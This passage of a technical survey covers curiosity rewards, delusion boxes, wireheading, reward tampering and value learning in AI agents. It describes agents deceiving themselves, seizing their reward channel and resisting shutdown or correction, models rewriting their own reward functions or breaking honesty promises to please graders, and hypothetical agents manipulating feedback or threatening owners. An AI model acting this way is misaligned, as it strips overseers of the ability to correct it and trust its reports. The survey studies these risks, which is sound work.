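An answer whose tokens each had probability 0.9 gets 0.11, and one whose tokens each had probability 0.5 gets 0.69. A cap keeps the bonus below a fraction of the task reward $r$:

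$$\tilde r=r+\min\!\left(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\;\alpha B\right).$$

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, with $\kappa=2$ and $\alpha=1$. The predictable right answer then gets 1.11, the surprising one gets 1.5, and every wrong answer gets 0. Random text is the language model's equivalent of a noisy television, and because of the cap it also gets 0 unless it ends in the right answer.

The cap also means that if every answer the model tries is wrong and earns 0, every bonus is 0, so the model gets no guidance when it most needs to explore. Other strategies in the survey address this case, such as branching at important points in the reasoning or starting with easier problems. If wrong answers earn −1 instead, surprising mistakes get a bonus, but in this example it raises their reward to at most −0.5, below that of any right answer.

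Even with a cap on the bonus, the model earns more for an unusual correct solution than for a plain one. If the checking program has a flaw, a surprising way of exploiting it would also earn more than an ordinary correct answer. The bonus rewards originality and undetected cheating alike, so the quality of the checker matters more with the bonus than without it.

CDE's second curiosity signal resembles ensemble disagreement. It is the variance of the estimates given to the same material by several critics, which are networks that estimate how much reward an answer will bring.

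*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) uses a curiosity bonus in a riskier setting, where the reward comes from the model's own outputs and no program checks the answer. The main reward is higher for answers that different chains of reasoning consistently support. Training tends to make a model's answers more alike, which leaves fewer distinct answers to compare, so the method adds a bonus for reasoning steps to which the model assigned low probability. A penalty based on KL divergence stops a few extremely improbable tokens from dominating the bonus. No task reward limits the bonus, and a model that became consistently wrong could still score well.

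Curiosity can also guide a language model without entering its reward. *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026) describes an agent that operates phone applications. When the agent is uncertain in an unfamiliar application, it looks up outside information and writes itself a reference card for that application. Uncertainty triggers a search but adds nothing to the agent's reward, so the agent has no incentive to stay uncertain.

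## Agents that can alter their own observations

An agent that can switch on a noisy television has some control over what it observes. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau give four agents a delusion box, which lets them control their observations completely. They argue that the agents that seek reward, a fixed goal or correct predictions would all use the box to deceive themselves, while the knowledge-seeking agent would mostly leave it alone.

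### Four agents and a box

The box sits between the agent and the rest of the world, which Ring and Orseau call the inner environment. Each action has two parts. One part acts on the inner environment in the ordinary way. The other part is a program $d_t$, which the box runs on the percept $\tilde e_t$ that the inner environment sends back:

$$e_t=d_t(\tilde e_t).$$

At first the box passes every percept through unchanged. The agent's program can alter a single number, as in "set the reward to 1", or hide the inner environment completely, as in "always show a finished house". The inner environment has no access to the program, so it can't penalize the agent for writing one. The box stands for any shortcut to high utility, such as reprogramming the hardware that gives out rewards.

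All four agents use the same planning scheme as Orseau's knowledge-seeker and differ only in their utility and in which future steps count.

| Agent | Utility of a history | Future steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The latest reward, between 0 and 1 | The next $m$ steps, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when the percepts meet the goal, otherwise 0 | All steps, each half as much as the one before |
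| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted the latest percept correctly, otherwise 0 | The next $m$ steps, equally |
| Knowledge-seeking | $-\xi(h)$, minus the history's prior probability | Only the step $m$ steps ahead |

The goal-seeker can reach its goal only once. The knowledge-seeker is the original entropy-seeking agent, Square-KSA. Ring and Orseau assume that the agents have unlimited computing power and have already explored enough to think it very likely that a box exists.

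### Three agents that deceive themselves

Let $P$ be the probability the reward-seeker gives to the box existing, and let $r$ be the average reward it gets by acting honestly. If the box exists, using it brings a reward of 1 at every step. If it doesn't, trying to use it brings at least 0. Using the box is therefore worth at least $P$ per step. Acting honestly is worth $r$ if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't. The agent is certain to prefer the box once

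$$P>Pr+(1-P),\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad P>\frac{1}{2-r}.$$

The threshold is 2/3 when the honest reward is 0.5 and 0.91 when it is 0.9. A designer can raise the threshold by increasing the reward for honest work. But unless that reward is already at the maximum, the threshold stays below 1, and enough evidence will always push the agent past it.

The agent may well switch earlier, because the calculation assumes that a world without a box would give perfect rewards. If honest work earns $r$ in either case, the agent prefers the box once $P>r$, which lowers the threshold in the first example from 2/3 to 0.5.

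Suppose the goal-seeker's goal is for its camera to show a finished house. It needs $l$ steps to build the house and $f$ steps to fake the images with the box. Each step of delay halves the value of success, so using the box is worth at least $P\times2^{-f}$ and building is worth at most $2^{-l}$. The agent therefore uses the box if $P>2^{f-l}$. If building takes 20 steps and faking takes one, a probability $P$ of about one in 500,000 is enough. The threshold is this low because the discount is steep. An agent that did not discount delayed success would choose whichever route was more likely to succeed, which could easily still be the box.

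The prediction-seeker learns about the box before it learns about the world behind it. A predictor that averages over programs makes roughly $\log_2(1/w)$ errors before it settles on a hypothesis with starting weight $w$. Many possible worlds contain a box, and together they have far more weight than the true world alone. If their total weight is 1/1,000 and the true world's is $2^{-1000}$, the agent makes about ten errors before it is convinced that the box exists and about a thousand before it understands the world. After the first ten, it can set the box to show the same percept forever and predict every percept correctly.

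These two agents blind themselves because they have to overwrite their observations. The reward-seeker has to change only the reward and can still observe everything else.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, points out that these arguments are not complete proofs, although Ring and Orseau write them formally. Ring and Orseau call them "statements" and "arguments". Once the reward-seeker believes in the box, its preference follows from simple arithmetic. The assumption that it will come to believe in the box is weaker, because a reward-maximising agent can stop exploring too early and might never find the box, which would protect the designer only by accident.

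### Can an agent fake knowledge?

In his interview with Muehlhauser, Orseau explained why a knowledge-seeking agent has no reason to fake its observations. Unlike rewards, he said, knowledge "cannot be faked by manipulating the environment", because the agent already knows whatever it would introduce. He thought knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial goal with this property, but he was not certain.

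Suppose a knowledge-seeking agent starts with 1,024 equally likely deterministic hypotheses, 64 of which include a delusion box. The agent programs the box to show a blue square, and a blue square appears, which no hypothesis without a box predicted. The 64 remaining hypotheses have a total weight of 1/16. They all agree on what the box will do with a program like this, so showing more squares can't rule any of them out. Observing the inner environment could reduce the remaining weight to 1/1,024, so the agent stops using the box after testing it and observes the inner environment instead.

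This is why Ring and Orseau claim only that the agent won't use the box consistently. The agent might still test the box, or use it to run a harmless program that loses no information, such as one that swaps black and white. Their argument also assumes an optimal agent that knows the true environment, and so knows in advance which actions will rule out the most hypotheses. They expect a learning agent to end up behaving similarly but don't prove it.

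For the later information-seeking agent, a short proof covers learners too. The expected information gain from a percept is the average of $\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\xi)$ over the agent's hypotheses. If the agent knows how the box works, every hypothesis passes through the same program $d$, and a standard result called the data-processing inequality gives

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(d(\nu)\,\|\,d(\xi)\big)\le\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\xi).$$

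The agent can never expect to learn more from a rewritten percept than from the original, because it could have applied the rewriting program to the original itself. The same reasoning covers plans of any length, because the inner environment doesn't react to the program.

A test that identifies the right one of two equally likely hypotheses 90% of the time gives the agent 0.53 bits of information. A box that reverses every result doesn't change this, since the agent can undo the reversal. A box that reverses a random tenth of the results reduces the gain to 0.32 bits, and one that always shows the same result reduces it to 0.

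### Noise and difficult calculations

The proof doesn't cover the 2011 agent, which values improbable percepts. If the box can show enough random patterns, the agent prefers the box to an informative test, just as it prefers rolling a die to such a test.

Hibbard (2014) argues in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that a knowledge-seeking agent may prefer the real environment to the delusion box if the box can't produce every observation with equal probability and the agent can't predict the environment. Orseau similarly conceded to Muehlhauser that one could well consider the 2011 agent's addiction to noise "self-delusion". The information-seeking agent avoids this problem because even random programs can't increase its expected gain.

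Limited computing power is a harder problem, because a real machine can write a program without knowing what it will output. Suppose an agent tells the box to display the decimal digits of $\pi$, starting from the billionth. An ideal agent knows the program's output, so it gives each correct digit a probability of 1. A limited agent that can't calculate the digits in time may consider all ten possibilities equally likely, which gives each digit an entropy of about 3.3 bits. If that agent seeks entropy, it could watch the digits forever, even though the box contains no randomness.

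A limited information-seeking agent's behavior depends on its hypotheses. If they describe only the physical world and all give each digit a probability of 1/10, the agent gains no information by watching the digits. But if it treats each digit as a separate unknown fact, it gains 3.3 bits from each one. The agent does learn arithmetic this way, but nothing about the world behind the box. Orseau's reason for the exemption, that the agent already knows what it would introduce, is false for such an agent.

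For a network that can't learn to predict the digits, the box would act like a noisy television, so a prediction-error bonus would persist while a disagreement bonus would fade. Either bonus is stored as a number in the computer's memory, and an agent that could write to that memory could raise the bonus without changing what its sensors receive.

Hibbard objects more broadly to relying on knowledge-seeking. He considers its utility function too specialised to protect agents built for other purposes, and instead proposes utilities defined on the agent's model of the world.

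### When the agent's code can change

So far the agents have risked nothing by using the box, because they can't die. In the second half of *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau put each agent's code inside the environment, which can read and overwrite it. A separate, infinitely fast computer runs whatever code the environment returns. The agent can also propose changes to its own code as part of each action.

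For comparison, they define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 when its code is identical to the original and 0 otherwise. They argue that the best policy for a reward-seeker with a delusion box is the same as the survival agent's.

Their argument uses a simple case in which the environment can replace the reward-seeker with only one other program, a "simpleton" that always acts the same way and sets the box to give a reward of 0. The unmodified reward-seeker sets it to give 1, so its reward is 1 exactly when its code is intact, and its utility is the same as the survival agent's.

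The argument applies to agents that know their environment, and it depends on the replacement program giving a low reward. If the simpleton left the reward at 1, the original agent would lose nothing by being replaced. Ring and Orseau still consider the result a reasonable guide to more general cases.

The two-part action makes this agent more worrying than one that only uses its box, because one part can supply the maximum reward while the other defends the agent in the real world. Suppose the agent plans 100 steps ahead and has a 1% chance of being permanently replaced at each step. Its expected reward is about 63. Reducing the risk to 0.1% raises that to about 95. The self-modifying agent in Aslanides's maze did nothing useful after it took control of its reward, but nothing in that maze threatened it.

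Survival conflicts with self-deception for the goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker, because an agent that overwrites its percepts can't see danger coming. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeker might first make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating before using the delusion box, or it might pursue its goal without deceiving itself if that isn't too dangerous. The prediction-seeker has to observe the world to stay safe, but doing so causes prediction errors.

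A survival agent may also stop exploring. In Ring and Orseau's example, one action makes the environment delete the agent's program for a single step. After this happens enough times, the agent never takes that action again, so it won't find out whether the action has since become harmless.

The knowledge-seeker also protects its code, since a simpleton can't choose informative actions, but it values survival only as a means to knowledge. A sealed, unchanging room would be ideal for a survival agent but nearly worthless to a knowledge-seeker that still had things to learn outside. Ring and Orseau illustrate the difference with a similar agent that gets a utility of 1 whenever a percept surprises it. If an agent whose code has been replaced receives only predictable percepts, the original agent must protect its code to keep being surprised, but doing so doesn't guarantee surprises.

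Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, because it behaves as designed. In their idealised setting, it does follow its specification more closely than the other three agents. But this is no reason to think people would want the specified behaviour, and Hibbard warns that knowledge-seeking agents can still take harmful actions as a means to their goal.

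### The argument that advanced agents will seize their reward

Ring and Orseau assume that the world contains a delusion box. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022) that a sufficiently capable reward-maximiser would find a way to build one itself. Dixon-Luinenburg (2020) notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued before Ring and Orseau that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

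In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes the argument using a thought experiment about a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward. Cohen assumes the box is always right, so the designers have measured exactly what they want.

The agent's past rewards fit two explanations equally well. On the distal model, the reward is the number on the box. On the proximal model, it is the number the camera sees. The two come apart if someone holds a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The argument then needs six premises:

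1. An advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a human would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It doesn't start out considering the distal model far more plausible than the proximal one.
4. Testing the two models costs little.
5. If the agent has a rich enough set of actions, some course of action would let it take over and secure its reward.
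6. An advanced agent can probably beat less capable opponents at any game that it is possible to win.

The first four premises lead the agent to run the test. Suppose the camera usually shows 0.6, running the test means losing one step's reward, and the agent could show the camera a 1 at every later step if the proximal model is right. An agent that plans 1,000 steps ahead should run the test if it gives the proximal model a probability above 0.15%. An agent that plans five steps ahead needs a probability above 37.5%, and one that plans two steps ahead should never run it.

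The test refutes the distal model, because the computer passes on whatever the camera sees. From then on, the agent maximises the number the camera sees. Under premises 5 and 6, this leads to catastrophe. If the agent covered the camera with a piece of paper, people would be alarmed and switch it off, so it has to make sure that nobody can. It can also never be certain of its future rewards. In an essay republished by The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter explain that more energy can always slightly reduce the remaining risk from asteroids, cosmic rays or "meddling humans". The agent would therefore compete with people for all available energy, including what they need to grow food.

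Cohen accepts that premise 3 can fail. A chess program has no good reason to consider a model in which it is on Earth and a computer decides whether it has won, because the model "I get a reward for winning" is much simpler. The premise is more plausible for an agent whose work already requires a detailed model of cameras and computers.

Designers might try to teach the agent the distal model by holding false numbers up to the camera during training and pressing a button to mark them as invalid. But the agent could then adopt the model "the reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button", which fits the data just as well. Cohen thinks that complicating the proximal model this way might eventually make an agent disregard it, and would like researchers to investigate this possibility.

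Cohen's interviewers suggested that an agent could more easily change the reward in its own memory than take over the world. Cohen replied that it would have to do both, because people could still shut down an agent with a perfect score in its memory. They also asked whether other advanced agents could restrain it. He thinks those agents would have no reason to refuse an offer of maximum reward for everyone involved.

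### Do trained systems pursue reward at all?

Alex Turner raises the objection most relevant to trained systems, arguing that reward is not the optimisation target. In training, reward determines how the algorithm changes a policy. This doesn't imply that the resulting policy has any concept of reward or has the goal of obtaining it, just as breeding dogs for a trait doesn't teach the dogs what the breeder wants.

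Cohen replied on Hear This Idea that some tasks require an agent to discover partway through what counts as success. An agent that plays a series of new video games must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. It can then interfere with that observation, even if nobody calls the observation a reward. He also finds it hard to believe that a system could obtain far more reward than any human without trying to.

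The first reply is stronger than the second because it specifies which agents are at risk, namely those that keep learning their goal from signals they could alter. The second reply is that an agent may pursue something that was only correlated with reward in training, in which case it might have no reason to tamper with the camera.

Human evolution seems to support Turner. Natural selection favours people who leave more descendants, yet few people care about this for its own sake, and most men do not donate to sperm banks. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and can test a policy only by having someone live it out. A learning algorithm with a model of the world can train on imagined situations, including ones that have never occurred, and correct a policy before its approximate goal causes mistakes.

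Cohen doesn't consider the outcome inevitable, and several designs are meant to make a premise false. An agent that cares only about the next few rewards has little reason to run the test or take over the world, but one that maximises reward over the next hour might break the clock that marks the end of the hour. Another design, meant to make premise 5 false, seals the agent in a room with the person who rewards it and ends its task when the door opens.

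*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), an earlier paper by Cohen and Hutter, targets premise 2. An ordinary Bayesian agent benefits from testing whether its reward comes from a keyboard or from its operators' satisfaction. A sufficiently pessimistic agent judges each action by whichever of its plausible models predicts the least reward. One of those models predicts that seizing the keyboard would displease the operators and bring little reward, so the agent doesn't try it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) addresses the broader problem, using causal influence diagrams to formalise how an agent might shortcut its reward signal.

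### Evidence from language models

Experiments since 2022 have tested some of the premises on language models, but the fix depends on the kind of failure they found. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes wireheading, in which an agent interferes with the measurement of its reward, from other reward hacking, in which the measurement works as designed but captures the task badly. A better reward function can fix the other reward hacking, but preventing wireheading requires a design in which the agent can't control its reward signal.

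*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) provides evidence mainly of the second kind. In small text-based worlds, leading models earned high visible rewards while failing safety objectives hidden from them. Further reinforcement learning, tested on models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, didn't correct this. The models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy early, and they settled on it before they came across the safe one. Neither an entropy bonus nor prompts to explore solved the problem.

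In a 2024 study, Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some models then tampered directly by rewriting their own reward function, which they had not been trained to do. This happened in fewer than 1% of trials, but neither training against the earlier gaming nor training the models to be harmless eliminated it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews this experiment and a second study of reward hacking, and rates the overall evidence "weakly plausible". Because the rates were low and the training was artificial, it is unclear whether models would tamper under natural conditions.

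In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) address Turner's objection more directly. They accept that a model can earn high rewards without representing reward, so they measure whether its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader (the automated process that scores its answers) rewards. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and company leaders who prefer honesty. For the other, they swapped the two preferences. A model that aims to follow its developers' wishes should do what the leaders prefer in both cases, and a reward-seeker should do what the grader rewards.

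The researchers applied this to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model taken during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one test, a model could finish a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

| Snapshot | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

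The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In 14 coding evaluations, the snapshots also tended to side with the grader more as training went on, while their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests increased its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 points.

These results count against the view that reward only shapes a policy from outside. At least some training teaches models to represent the source of their reward and act on their beliefs about it, which is close to Cohen's first premise. But in these tests the models tried to please the grader, not to take control of it. Højmark and colleagues say that a reward-seeker might try to take control "in the limit", but their experiments don't test this.

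## Utilities defined on the world rather than on observations

A history utility takes only actions and percepts as input. *Math for AI safety* explains that this is a problem because an agent's observation is a noisy and lossy function of the state of the world, so different states can look the same. An agent with a history utility can therefore fake success, as the goal-seeker does with its delusion box.

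Suppose a designer wants diamonds, and the agent can either dig, which produces a diamond with probability 0.3 and shows it on camera, or tape a photograph of a diamond over the lens. If a diamond on camera has utility 1, digging has expected utility 0.3 and the photograph has utility 1. Because the history also records actions, the designer could set the utility to 0 whenever the agent tapes something to the lens, but would have to foresee and forbid every similar trick, such as holding the photograph in front of the camera. Under the utility the designer intended, which is 1 for a real diamond, digging still has expected utility 0.3 and the photograph has utility 0.

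### A utility that takes the program as input

In 2012, Alex Mennen proposed a utility of this kind in reply to Heinisch's version of AIXI. In AIXI's hypotheses, everything that happens follows from the agent's actions and the program $q$ that computes the environment. For a lifetime of $m$ steps, AIXI's next action is

$$\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\ldots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;\sum_{q:\,q(a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}\big(r_k+\ldots+r_m\big)\,2^{-\ell(q)} .$$

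The inner sum covers every program that would answer the actions $a_{1:m}$ with the percepts $e_{1:m}$, and $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits. Mennen replaces the rewards with a utility that depends on the program:

$$\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\ldots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;\sum_{q:\,q(a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}U(q,a_{1:m})\,2^{-\ell(q)} .$$

The percepts still determine which programs remain possible, but they no longer contribute to utility themselves. In a program where the photograph covers the lens, there is no new diamond, so $U$ is 0. For an infinite lifetime, Mennen adds a continuity condition much like the one in Wyeth and Hutter's existence theorem.

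Heinisch noted that such a utility is still a special case of a history utility. Define

$$u(h)=\frac{\sum_q U(q,a_{1:m})\,2^{-\ell(q)}}{\sum_q 2^{-\ell(q)}},$$

where both sums cover the programs that fit the history $h$. This is the expected value of $U$ given $h$, and an agent that maximises it makes the same choices as Mennen's agent. A history utility can therefore resist the photograph trick, but only if it contains a complete inference from percepts to the world behind them. Mennen's version leaves that inference to the agent's beliefs, and the designer specifies what is valuable in each possible world.

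### Finding diamonds in a program

That specification has to work for every program, and programs can represent the same world in very different ways. One program might store the position of every atom, so the designer could search for carbon atoms in a diamond lattice. Another might compute quantum fields and contain no list of atoms. A third might calculate only the camera's images, without representing the objects in them. A rule written for the first program could find no diamonds in the others, or match unrelated data by accident. People would be harder to find than diamonds because nobody has an exact physical description of a person.

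The agent can't use evidence to distinguish two programs that respond identically to every sequence of actions, so evidence won't fix a rule that fails on one of them. If one program is ten bits longer, it always has 1/1,024 of the other's weight. If $U$ recognises diamonds only in the longer program, then, counting only these two programs, digging has less than a thousandth of the value the designer intended, however many diamonds the agent digs up.

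Heinisch objected that the designer would still have to specify which combinations of actions and programs contain a delusion box. Mennen replied that AIXI already considers programs that mimic another program's percepts while doing something else in the background. This answers whether the agent would suspect a deception, but doesn't explain how $U$ would detect what the program is doing in the background.

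### Learning the model first

Hibbard defines utility in two steps to avoid having to interpret every program. The agent infers a model of its environment from its interactions, then computes utility from the model's internal states. The designer can't refer to parts of a model that doesn't exist yet, and instead writes specifications that the agent later matches to structures in the model. These specifications rely on assumptions about the environment, so Hibbard accepts that the method won't work in every environment, but he expects it to work for agents that people build to act in the physical world.

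A specification can match the wrong structure. If it describes people as human-shaped objects that talk, a shop-window dummy with a loudspeaker may qualify.

A plan's utility also depends on which model the agent uses to evaluate it. The agent's current model predicts that taping a photograph of a diamond to the lens will produce no diamond, so the plan has utility 0. If the agent instead used the model it would later infer from the new images, and that model wrongly included a real diamond, the plan would have utility 1 and the agent would have a reason to mislead itself.

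Hibbard later argued that people can't adequately describe their values with any set of rules, and that agents should learn those values instead.

### An agent that is unsure what it wants

Daniel Dewey had already proposed an agent of this kind, a value learner, in 2011. It has a list of candidate utility functions and treats its history as evidence about which one is right. It values an action $a$ at

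$$\sum_{h}P(h\mid a)\sum_{U}P(U\mid h)\,U(h),$$

where $h$ ranges over the complete histories that might follow. The designer doesn't need to know the right utility function, but must include it among the candidates, put all the candidates on a common scale, and specify through $P(U\mid h)$ what counts as evidence for each. If the candidates are themselves functions of percepts, the agent can still fake what they measure.

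Suppose a robot has one shift in which it can make 10 paper clips or 6 pencils. Its designer wants only one of the two, and the robot gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. Each item of the right kind is worth 1 and each item of the wrong kind is worth 0. If the robot starts work at once, it makes paper clips, with an expected utility of 5. If it first asks the designer, it loses a tenth of the shift but then makes the right product, which is worth

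$$0.5\times9+0.5\times5.4=7.2 .$$

The robot asks because the answer could change what it makes. Unlike an information-seeking agent, it would give up nothing to learn the colour of a pebble that did not affect its work.

The robot's curiosity is limited in the same way as any Bayes-optimal agent's. Let $p$ be the probability it assigns to pencils. Asking is worth $9-3.6p$, while starting at once is worth the larger of $10(1-p)$ and $6p$, so the robot asks only if $p$ is between about 0.16 and 0.94. A robot that begins 90% sure of paper clips doesn't ask, and one time in ten it wastes its whole shift. If the job lasts ten shifts, a single answer is useful for longer, and the lower threshold falls to about 0.017.

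### The temptation to influence the evidence

Armstrong (2015) points out in *Motivated Value Selection* that an agent that learns values already has some values while it learns. Those values can affect how willing it is to learn new ones, and can lead it to manipulate the learning process.

The robot could ask a leading question that the designer will answer with "paper clips" whatever the truth. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) uses a similar question as an example of misleading data. The paper separates the agent from a reward predictor, which learns from human data what to reward. If the predictor treats every answer as true, the leading question makes it assign probability 1 to paper clips. The robot foresees this and expects a score of 9 from asking it, compared with 7.2 from asking an honest question. But the true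 expected utility of asking the leading question is only $0.5\times9=4.5$, less than the robot would have earned by not asking anything.

How the agent evaluates its plans determines whether it wants to do this. Everitt and Hutter compare several methods, which give the following values in the robot's case:

| How the robot scores a plan | Start at once | Honest question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|---|
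| By what a naive predictor will believe afterwards | 5 | 7.2 | 9 |
| By what the predictor believes now | 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| By the robot's own Bayesian beliefs | 5 | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| By the answer an honest question would have produced | 5 | 7.2 | 4.5 |

Under the second method, the robot has no incentive to mislead the predictor, but it also has no reason to ask, and it may even want to prevent an answer. Suppose the designer is about to announce the right product without being asked. The robot's plan to make paper clips is worth 5 by its present beliefs. Once the announcement changes its goal, it will make pencils half the time, which is worth $0.5\times5+0.5\times3=4$ by the same beliefs. A robot that foresaw the change would give up as much as a fifth of its shift to stop the designer from speaking.

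An agent with Bayesian beliefs avoids both problems, because it can't expect to move its beliefs in a chosen direction and it learns nothing from an answer it can already predict. Such an agent is Dewey's agent with an evidence rule that agrees with its beliefs about the world. Armstrong also finds that the problem can be fully solved for agents with probability distributions over utility functions, though this may be too restrictive for general agents. A reply to Dewey titled *value learners and wireheading* explains that traditional wireheading is impossible for a value learner because its utility changes by an abstract rule, not by a physical process. The agent applies the same rule when it predicts the consequences of its plans. But the naive predictor also follows an abstract rule, so this protection depends on how good the rule is.

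Where full Bayesian reasoning is impractical, Everitt and Hutter suggest a test that forbids any plan expected to change the predictor's beliefs on average. An honest question moves the predictor's probability of paper clips to 1 or 0 with equal chance, so the average stays at 0.5 and the question passes. The leading question always moves it to 1 and fails. But the test can also forbid honest questions. If the robot has overheard enough to be 90% sure of pencils while the predictor is still at 0.5, an honest question would lower the predictor's expected probability of paper clips to 0.1. Everitt and Hutter warn that in some cases no plan may pass.

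The last method in the table scores each plan by the data that a fixed default policy would have produced. The robot can't improve its score with a leading question, since the default policy wouldn't have asked one. But the designer has to choose a good default. If the default policy never asks about the product, even an honest answer to a real question leaves the score unchanged, and the robot goes straight to making paper clips. Everitt and Hutter suggest a knowledge-seeking policy as one possible default, because it might reach more situations where people provide useful data. That policy would supply the hypothetical data used for scoring, but it wouldn't choose the agent's actions.

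### Where misalignment can enter

Asking leading questions is one of the problems Everitt and Hutter catalogue. They draw a causal diagram of each kind of agent and check, at every point, whether a function could be wrong or a signal misleading, and whether the agent could alter either. Most of their examples are hypothetical.

| What the agent can alter | Example | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
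| The reward signal | A program that maintains a computer system finds the variable storing its reward, raises it, and encrypts the system so that nobody can lower it | Score imagined futures with the current reward function |
| The reward function | A machine that receives wireless updates writes its own, which always gives the maximum | The same, plus planning that takes changes to the agent into account |
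| Its own observations | A surveillance agent with a reward for low crime blacks out its cameras | A person who keeps correcting the reward predictor (a partial remedy) |
| The data from people | A program that runs a city fills in the residents' feedback form itself | The last two methods above, or the test, with data about many situations |
| The people | A household robot threatens to break its owner's records unless it gets full reward | As for the data from people |

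The remedy in the first row is a small change to the formula. An ordinary learner maximises $\sum_k\gamma^k r_k$, the rewards it will receive. Everitt and Hutter's alternative maximises

$$\sum_k\gamma^k\tilde R_t(ao_{1:k}),$$

where $\tilde R_t$ is the reward function at the present time $t$ and $ao_{1:k}$ is an imagined sequence of actions and observations. Overwriting the reward variable brings a high $r_k$ in the first formula. In the second, the agent has to judge the imagined future with a function that its later actions can't change. Planning this way probably requires an explicit model of the environment, which many practical learners don't have.

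Since $\tilde R_t$ still takes observations as input, the agent still has an incentive to put the photograph over the lens. Everitt and Hutter represent the designer's true preferences as a utility over world states, but they don't assume that a machine can observe those states. They rely on a person to notice the photograph and correct the reward predictor, so that the trick no longer earns a high reward. How well this works depends on how quickly the predictor learns and how easily the agent can find another trick.

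The predictor is harder to deceive when it has data about situations other than the present one. With only a reward signal, it can't distinguish a good situation from one where the agent has corrupted the signal, because both produce a high number. If a person also compares two imagined outcomes, or says in advance that blacking out the cameras would be bad, the predictor can check one source against another. With rich enough data of this kind, it can infer the right utility even if some of the data is corrupt. How rich the data must be is an open question.

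None of the remedies in the catalogue corrects a fixed reward function that was wrong from the start. One of its real examples is the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, where an agent learned that it could score more by circling and hitting the same targets than by winning the race. Adding a human evaluator introduces other errors. In another real case, an agent that was supposed to grasp an object placed its hand so that it only appeared to the evaluator to be holding it.

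Everitt and Hutter also derive a bound that connects these failures to an agent's usefulness. With both utilities on a common scale,

$$\text{value to the designer}\;\ge\;\text{value by the agent's own utility}-\text{misalignment},$$

where misalignment is the expected absolute difference between the two utilities along the histories the agent produces. A badly misaligned agent can still be useful if it is too weak to exploit the difference, and Everitt and Hutter thought that this described most AI systems in 2018. They expect the luck to run out as agents get better at maximising their own utility.

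### Would the agent rewrite its utility function?

An agent with a good utility function might replace it with one that is easier to satisfy. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that capable systems will tend to preserve their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future self still pursues it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that whether an agent does this depends on how it calculates value.

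Their example is a chess program that plays through a text interface. A bug lets it submit a command that changes its utility function to "always 1". Suppose that the program earns an average utility of 0.5 per step by playing well, that it would earn nothing once it stopped caring about chess, and that the discount factor is 0.9. Everitt and colleagues define three agents, which would value the two options as follows:

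| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects its future actions to come from | Keep the utility | Rewrite it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Its current policy | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its current utility function | Its current policy | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | Its current utility function | The policy it will have then | 5 | 0.5 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its utility function, and might then care only about surviving to enjoy the result. The ignorant agent doesn't understand that the command would change how it plays, so it is indifferent to the command and may ruin itself by accident. The realistic agent keeps its utility function because, if it changed it, its later self would play pointless moves. The 0.5 in its last column therefore comes entirely from the step on which it would make the change.

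Hibbard had already proved that an agent which considers such changes will not modify its utility function, assuming it changes itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues drop that assumption. They prove that any policy a realistic agent later adopts is as good as the original one by the original utility, however the agent breaks ties, at least in the situations it actually reaches. Their agents know exactly how each action would change them, which a real machine would have to learn.

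This result covers the utility function but not its input. A realistic chess program whose utility is the reward it receives would still alter the chessboard software to report wins.

A realistic agent will also resist correction if the designer discovers an error in its utility function. An ignorant agent won't resist, but Everitt and Hutter point out that it may have built helper agents, and correcting the original agent would not correct them.

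Agents that act at random now and then, or use Thompson sampling, usually expect less utility than they would get by following their current beliefs. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent able to edit its own policy may therefore change itself to stop exploring. The optimality theorems for exploring agents assume that the exploration rule stays in place. Dewey's agent has no such reason to stop asking about its utility when asking is worthwhile, because its average over candidate utilities, $\sum_U P(U\mid h)U(h)$, is one fixed function of the history, and gathering evidence raises the expected value of that function. But the agent would also defend a faulty evidence rule against a designer who wanted to replace it.

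### Universal agents with goals that users specify

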